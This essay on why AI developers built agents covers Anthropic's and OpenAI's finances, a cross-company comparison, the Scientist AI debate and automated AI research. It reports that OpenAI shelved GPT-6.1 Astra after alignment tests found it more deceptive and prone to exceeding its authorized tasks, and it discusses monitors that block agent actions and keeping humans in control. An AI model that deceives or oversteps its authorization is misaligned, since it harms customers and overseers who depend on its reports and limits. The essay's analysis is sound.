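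Anthropic could pay its bills for a while without growing. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its operations had brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over nine months. The $69.8 billion due over the following year was close to what it would earn in a year at the third-quarter rate. But the remaining $378 billion due before 2031 averages about $116 billion a year. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue averaging about $200 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, a level it reportedly hoped to reach only by the end of the decade. The comparison is rough because some of the spending will pay for infrastructure that lasts beyond 2030, but it suggests that Anthropic has committed itself to growing at least as fast as it had hoped.

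Anthropic also depends on frequent releases. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Pausing releases for six months wouldn't necessarily lose it that much revenue, since most customers would presumably keep using the older Claude if no rival had anything better. But rivals usually do have something better within six months, and customers can change models easily. Sacra describes companies moving work between Anthropic and OpenAI as each new release changes which model is best for a task.

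### OpenAI's turn toward coding and business

OpenAI had even larger spending plans and less revenue. It projected spending roughly $856 billion on computing and infrastructure up to 2030, nearly twice what Anthropic has committed to spend before 2031, although OpenAI's total is a projection and not a sum of signed commitments like Anthropic's. The valuation OpenAI was seeking in December 2026 implied expected revenue of about $35 billion for the year. At that rate, the projected spending equals almost 25 years of revenue.

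In April 2026 Bloomberg cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and sales, partly because Anthropic was gaining among programmers and businesses. OpenAI disputed the report. The two companies' results show why OpenAI would want Anthropic's customers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August. Anthropic had only about 40 million customers, but its revenue over the 12 months to September was $35.3 billion, about what OpenAI expected for all of 2026. Nearly three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue came from 11,900 customers that had each spent $100,000 or more.

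OpenAI pursued Anthropic's coding customers. According to Sacra, it put more emphasis on Codex, began combining it with an office-work product called ChatGPT Work, and aggressively cut its prices for developers. This time, unlike during the code red, commercial pressure pushed OpenAI toward agents. The direction of that pressure depended on what the models could do, because Anthropic would not have had these customers without a coding agent that programmers wanted to pay for.

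Anthropic has also lost some of its older business by selling agents directly. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Cursor built one of its coding models on a freely available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In 2024, Sequoia had assured start-ups that model developers would leave them the work of turning models into products, but by 2026 a developer selling finished work had to accept that some of its customers would treat it as a competitor.

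### Consumer agents and the stock market

OpenAI also tried again with ordinary consumers. In September it launched personal agents called Dots for its more expensive plans, and on December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported that Dots can browse, send email and buy things on their own initiative through accounts the user connects, and that they compete with Meta's agent, Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

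Sign-ups are weak evidence that people want an agent, since most of ChatGPT Agent's early users soon stopped using it. Commercial pressure would explain OpenAI's decision to return to a product that had failed, but so would the improvement in models. The best score on OSWorld's desktop tasks roughly doubled between early 2025 and spring 2026. OpenAI was also more cautious this time, offering Dots to subscribers on more expensive plans about three months before it offered it to everyone on the $20 plan. It had offered ChatGPT Agent to both groups at launch.

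Investors were meanwhile losing some enthusiasm. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about how developers would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors were again asking the questions Cahn and Covello had raised in 2024 because, although agents now had billions in revenue, the commitments had grown as well.

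Anthropic still went public two weeks after that fall. Its initial public offering was the largest on record, at about $81 billion and $83 a share, and the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. The shares dropped below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above it. Some investors may be willing to wait decades for agents to take over paid work, but Anthropic has to pay its suppliers next year. Even if it had kept the whole $81 billion, the money would have covered only about 14 months of commitments at the coming year's rate.

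Disappointed shareholders can normally threaten to replace a listed company's managers, but Anthropic's have little chance of doing so. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally elects most of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz is less reassured, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These arrangements protect managers who want to give up revenue for safety, but they don't oblige managers to do so, and they don't lower the company's computing bills.

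### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026, with these pressures in place, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a frontier model due in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

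This is the clearest case in the record of a developer giving up a launch for a safety reason. OpenAI did not release what it had, even though it had missed targets, its rivals had new models and it faced enormous bills. This contradicts the version of the commercial explanation in which developers release whatever they can sell. Fourteen months earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent while acknowledging that it carried more overall risk than the product it replaced.

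But the decision may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a new model and could use an earlier Astra in the meantime. The delay was probably also easier to accept because OpenAI made the decision at the end of a quarter in which, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had struggled to compete with it.

The faults were also bad for business. A person using a deceptive chatbot may notice a false answer, but a company that gives a deceptive agent access to its code and customer records might not find out what the agent has done until much later. Few companies would knowingly buy an agent that goes beyond its authorized tasks. As OpenAI moved toward business customers, commercial pressure and caution more often favored the same decision. That gives large customers some power over how safe agents are, but only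 for faults that they would notice and that would harm them. Developers have much less commercial reason to hold back a model that serves its buyers well but puts everyone else at risk.

For a developer under competitive pressure, it is much harder to stop building the next model than to withhold one from sale for a few weeks. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will accept limits on the pace of development only if they apply to the whole industry. It also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use Claude to speed up its own research.

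## Companies under different financial pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than they earned in 2025, so we can't tell from their behavior what they would have done without that financial pressure. Organizations in different financial positions allow a partial comparison. Google and Meta made large profits, a hedge fund financed DeepSeek, investors gave the start-up Safe Superintelligence billions of dollars before it had a product, and university groups relied on grants. If the need for revenue turned developers toward agents, these organizations should have built them later or taken less interest in them.

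### Google

Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and could pay for its data centers out of its earnings. Its interest in agents was also much older than ChatGPT. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, became famous for programs that learned to play Atari games and Go through reinforcement learning.

Google still had a commercial reason to care about agents, because they threatened its search advertising business, which brought in about $198 billion in 2024, more than half of Alphabet's revenue. When someone searches for a hotel, hotels pay Google for clicks on their ads. If an agent compares the hotels and books a room, its user may never see an ad. Google could lose that user altogether to a rival's agent, but if the user chose Google's agent, the company could look for another way to charge the hotels. Google therefore had good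 reason to keep an agent ready, but much less reason to get people using it quickly.

Google's releases fit this fairly well. Google showed Project Mariner before OpenAI released Operator, but in 2025 it offered Mariner only to testers and, from May, to American subscribers paying about $250 a month. Subscribers on its $20 plan got a browser agent in January 2026, six months after OpenAI added ChatGPT Agent to its own $20 plan. But Mariner was also slow and made mistakes, which would explain the delay equally well.

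Google moved faster on coding agents, which take little away from search ads. It opened Jules to the public in May 2025. In July it agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to hire the leaders of Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI had been trying to buy, and to license Windsurf's technology. Google was profitable and didn't need the revenue, but it paid heavily because it was under pressure to keep up with rivals.

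According to *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the frontier was a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October 2026. Anthropic led on a broad index of test results, and Google led on a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Google's lead would suit a company that earns its money from ordinary people's questions, although such rankings change often.

### Meta

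Meta made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024, and advertising supplied about 98% of its revenue. It sold little software to businesses and gave its Llama models away, but its researchers had worked on agents early. In February 2023 they published Toolformer, a method for teaching a language model to call tools such as a calculator or search engine. They also helped write GAIA, the test on which Manus later claimed to have beaten OpenAI. In January 2025 Zuckerberg promised that Meta would build an AI engineer.

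Meta released nothing in 2025 that compared with Operator or Claude Code. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April. In June Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Zuckerberg put Scale's chief executive in charge of a reorganized AI division. At the end of the year Meta announced that it would buy Manus, but China later blocked the purchase. Meta's own agent, Muse, came out in 2026.

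Meta, a rich company with few software customers, came last. This is weaker evidence for the commercial explanation than it first appears, because Meta lacked a model good enough to run an agent and spent a great deal to catch up.

Butterfly Effect had no frontier model either, but it launched Manus by paying to use Claude. Meta could easily have afforded to do the same. It may have waited because it didn't need the money, or because Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a rival's model.

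### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, make a better comparison because they had similar models but different sources of money. High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was paying for DeepSeek's research at the time. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek had no immediate plans to raise outside capital and that its real problem was getting advanced chips. DeepSeek charged very little for access to its models and let anyone download them. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, depended on venture capital. Its investors, including Alibaba and Tencent, had valued it at about $3.3 billion in 2024, and Kimi was losing ground to larger companies' chatbots.

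Moonshot turned to agents only about six weeks before DeepSeek, and its lead should have been much longer if investors' demands set the direction of research. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on July 11, 2025, after training it on simulated tasks that involved thousands of real and invented tools. On August 21 DeepSeek released V3.1, which it called its first step toward the "agent era". In the developers' own tests, K2 solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified and V3.1 solved 66%. In December DeepSeek released V3.2, which it had trained for agent tasks in more than 1,800 artificial environments.

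DeepSeek also had a technical reason for not doing this sooner. In its January 2025 paper on R1, its first reasoning model, DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the answers took too long. A computer can compare a number with the right answer almost instantly, but running a large program's tests may take minutes, and training requires an enormous number of attempts. R1 was worse at calling tools than the model DeepSeek had built it from.

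The two companies differed more in what they sold. Moonshot added a research agent to Kimi in June 2025 and a mode for building websites and slides in September. DeepSeek launched no comparable agent that year and left others to build agents on its models.

DeepSeek is the best evidence in this comparison that a developer would train models to act as agents even if it did not need the revenue. The evidence would be stronger if DeepSeek had moved first. By August 2025 its researchers had seen Claude Code, Manus and K2, and they may only have been trying to keep up with competitors.

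### Safe Superintelligence and the universities

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They announced that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. They said this would leave their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Anthropic, which already had a large business, had been negotiating a valuation about twice as high in January.

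Safe Superintelligence raised billions without promising revenue from agents. But few founders have Sutskever's reputation, and with a few dozen employees and no customers, the company had much smaller computing bills than OpenAI. It published almost nothing about its research, so we don't know whether it was building agents. But in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2024, Sutskever predicted that superintelligent systems would be agents in a real sense, which he thought existing models barely were.

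University groups had no product to protect or revenue target to meet, and they built agents early. In April 2024 John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton released SWE-agent, a free coding agent. GPT-4 worked poorly with tools designed for people, so they gave it simpler commands. The model could search a project, read a file about a hundred lines at a time and replace a range of lines, and the program rejected any edit that broke the code's syntax. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system that did not act as an agent. On a smaller set, it solved 18% with the new commands and 11% with an ordinary command line.

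In July 2025 the same group published a version that was about 100 lines long and used only an ordinary command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified. The model had improved so much that it no longer needed most of the special commands, which strongly supports the capability explanation.

SWE-agent came out three weeks after Cognition demonstrated its own coding agent, Devin. The Princeton group behind SWE-agent had published SWE-bench five months before the demonstration, so its agent was hardly a hurried response. OpenDevin, another free coding agent, imitated Devin and took its name from it. Volunteers started the project within days of the demonstration, and later that year its leaders founded a company to sell it. Both projects depended on models that OpenAI and Anthropic had built with investors' money.

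### What the comparison can show

| Organization | Main source of money | Need for revenue, 2024–2025 | Agents by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investors and ChatGPT subscriptions | High | General agent on a $20 plan, coding agent |
| Anthropic | Investors and sales to businesses | High | Computer use for developers, coding agent, browser agent for subscribers |
| Google | Advertising | Low, but a search business to defend | Browser agent on a $250 plan, coding agents |
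| Meta | Advertising | Low | No comparable agent of its own |
| DeepSeek | Parent hedge fund | Low | Free models trained for agent tasks |
| Moonshot | Venture capital | High | Free model trained for agent tasks, agents in its chatbot |
| Safe Superintelligence | Venture capital | Low, while investors were patient | Nothing public |
| University groups | Grants and donations | None | Free coding agents from April 2024 |

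The need for revenue doesn't predict well which organizations built agents. Google, DeepSeek and the universities needed the money least and still built them, and Meta tried to. It better predicts which ones hurried to sell a general agent to consumers, as OpenAI and Moonshot did while Google and DeepSeek waited. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it needed revenue badly but first tested its browser agent with only 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, citing the risk of prompt injection.

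Eight organizations is a small sample, and they weren't independent. Their researchers read the same papers and reported scores on the same tests. Some also changed employers. Shunyu Yao worked on ReAct and SWE-agent before contributing to Operator. Sutskever helped lead OpenAI before co-founding Safe Superintelligence, and his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025. Because the organizations shared so many ideas and people, their similar decisions don't show that each would have made the same decision alone.

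Imitation is an even bigger problem. If OpenAI turned to agents only because it needed revenue, and the others followed because OpenAI was the leader, the table would look much the same, with agents at companies that didn't need the money. The university work weakens this objection somewhat. Universities published tests for agents, and SWE-agent itself, before the large developers were selling agents, which suggests that many researchers already saw agents as the obvious next step.

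### The case for AI that does not act

These companies all wanted agents, so comparing them can't show whether they could have taken a different direction. In February 2025, a month after the forecasts of a year of agents, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argued that they could. Yoshua Bengio is one of the researchers who made modern neural networks work. The paper argues that competition between companies and between countries was "selecting for AIs that are more agentic and autonomous", and that this made a loss of human control more likely.

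Bengio and colleagues base part of their case for the profit motive on an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion today. That is over 80 years of the world's current output, so it gives little idea of what any company expected to earn. They also mention military rivalry and developers' tendency to believe whatever suits their interests. They acknowledge that AI researchers had already pursued agency for decades because they took human thinking as their model. This older motive fits DeepMind's work on games and OpenAI's Universe better than the profit motive does.

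Their alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part, the world model, proposes theories that could account for the data and judges how probable each one is. The other part answers questions by combining what the theories imply:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories. Suppose a patient's symptoms make a bacterial infection 70% likely and a viral one 30% likely, and an antibiotic would help in 90% of bacterial cases and 5% of viral ones. The system would put the chance that the antibiotic helps at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 65%. It would report this number and leave the decision to a doctor.

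A chatbot could give the same answer, but developers train chatbots partly on whether people like their replies, which can reward flattery or deception. Bengio and colleagues want a training objective that doesn't depend on the effects of the system's answers on the world. The objective would also have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power should make the system more accurate and safer. They contrast this with experiments in which more heavily trained models became more prone to deceive.

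A Scientist AI could also supervise agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and a program would block the action if the probability was above a limit set by people. OpenAI similarly used a second model to monitor Operator's screen, but that was an ordinary model trained to detect attacks.

Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could easily turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and telling it what happened. AutoGPT used GPT-4 in roughly this way. A Scientist AI would therefore stay harmless only if its owners kept it secure and the law restricted how people could use it. Bengio and colleagues think that only global coordination can end the race, but that countries might agree more easily if they could get many of AI's benefits without agents.

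### The reply that agents are also more capable

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Branwen, 2016) argues that such a system would lose to agents anyway. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds a good route and leaves the driving to the user. The essay gives two reasons why people would not settle for AI that only advises them.

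The first is that people are slow. If human decisions take up a share *h* of the time a job needs, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can become at most twice as fast, and a two-hour programming task that needs 20 minutes of human attention at most six times as fast. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. This commercial argument applies equally to armies, and it doesn't depend on whether a company is losing money.

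The second reason is more about capability. A system that can choose which data to collect, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up should learn more from the same resources. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop early when the result is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Branwen adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

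Much of what happened later fits this argument. Reasoning models gave better answers once they could use tools. Coding agents correct their work by running tests, so in software the ability to act is hard to separate from the ability to be right.

But Branwen counts many things as actions, including how a network weights the parts of its input. Chatbots have always done that, and a Scientist AI could do it too. It could also recommend experiments for people to run, without being able to send an email or spend money. The argument about intelligence is therefore weaker against Bengio's proposal than against a simple lookup tool. Language models also still get most of their knowledge from predicting text that people wrote, which requires no action in the world. And an agent does at least as well as a tool only once it has learned when not to act, which Operator had not learned before OpenAI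 added safeguards.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that a system asked for the best plan would probably recommend using itself as an agent, since it would be its owner's most capable resource. The owner could refuse, but that would be difficult if competitors were taking the same advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, says that developers build agents because it makes business sense, and also that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

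### Whether developers passed over a workable alternative in 2025

Nobody had a Scientist AI to sell in 2025, so developers passed over a chance to find out whether the idea works, rather than a working alternative. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that June to build a Scientist AI, with about $30 million in donations. OpenAI had spent 260 times as much on research and development in 2024. Commercial pressure probably explains much of that gap, because a system that never acts can't take over a whole job, and investors were paying for the prospect that AI would.

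Simpler AI systems that answered questions or made predictions without taking actions were doing very well. ChatGPT earned far more than OpenAI's agents in 2025, and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A company could have built a large business on such systems.

Programmers already had assistants that only suggested code, but they bought agents anyway, while most ChatGPT subscribers kept to the chatbot. If AI companies had refused to sell agents in 2025, programmers would have been far more disappointed than anyone else, and they could have built agents themselves, as the Princeton group had already done.

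### Agents that speed up AI research

Developers also wanted agents for their own use. An agent that writes training code, runs experiments and analyzes the results could help its developer build the next model even if nobody else paid for it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the furthest stage of this "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. It says this has not happened and is not inevitable.

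OpenAI made research automation an explicit goal in October 2025. Altman said in a livestream that the company might have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. He called these aims the "core thrust of our research program". OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

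Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI helps double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's prospectus. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice such an acceleration only afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened once. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

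This was more a forecast than a measurement, and Anthropic did not publish enough for outsiders to check it. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model alone probably did not meet the threshold. METR, which had seen an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated from the report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

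Benaich reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured research and development work on models in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, by the same arithmetic Branwen applies to human decisions. To double the speed, agents would have to remove half the time research takes. The estimate of 1.35 understates their effect, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but it shows why a developer trying to speed up research would want agents that can handle whole projects.

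### Where this motive fits

The motive for automating research is partly commercial. Mowshowitz reads it as Anthropic's core business plan, because better models bring in customers. The potential gain is also much larger than researchers' salaries. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on computing for model research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). An agent that chose better experiments could save a good part of that.

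But an organization doesn't need customers to have this motive. Safe Superintelligence would have it, and so would a government laboratory or a nonprofit. Google had it too. In May 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that proposes changes to programs, tests them and keeps the best ones. Google had already used it to make part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

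This motive also leads to a different prediction from the investors' argument about wages. A developer that wants to speed up its own research should concentrate on programming and experiments and care little about sales or shopping. That is close to what worked in 2025, and Cat Wu's account of why Anthropic invested in Claude Code supports this explanation. But code was also easy to check and programmers were expensive, so the success of coding agents isn't enough to show which of the three explanations is right.

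Agents do not seem to have sped up research much by 2025. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had come from causes other than AI. If research automation influenced companies' decisions in 2024 and 2025, they were acting on gains they expected, as they were with agent revenue.

Some of that expectation was public before 2025. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that would work on keeping other AI systems under control. It promised the project a fifth of its computing power, but dissolved the team in May 2024. In a 2023 pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic may have meant that these models would help build their successors,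 or only that the leading companies would have the most money.

In 2024 developers wrote about research automation mainly as a danger. In October OpenAI published MLE-bench, which tests agents on 75 machine-learning competitions, partly to measure whether models could improve themselves. The best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research to its safety policy the same month, a week before it released computer use. Both companies evidently thought that agents might soon do AI research, but neither had yet given investors or the public a date.

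By 2026 Anthropic had a financial reason to emphasize AI that improves itself. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), on a Chinese technology news site, notes skeptics' objection that a prospectus is promotion as well as disclosure, and that the prospect of AI soon improving itself helps sell shares. The filing also says that Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible, and that it was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in control of the work. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.
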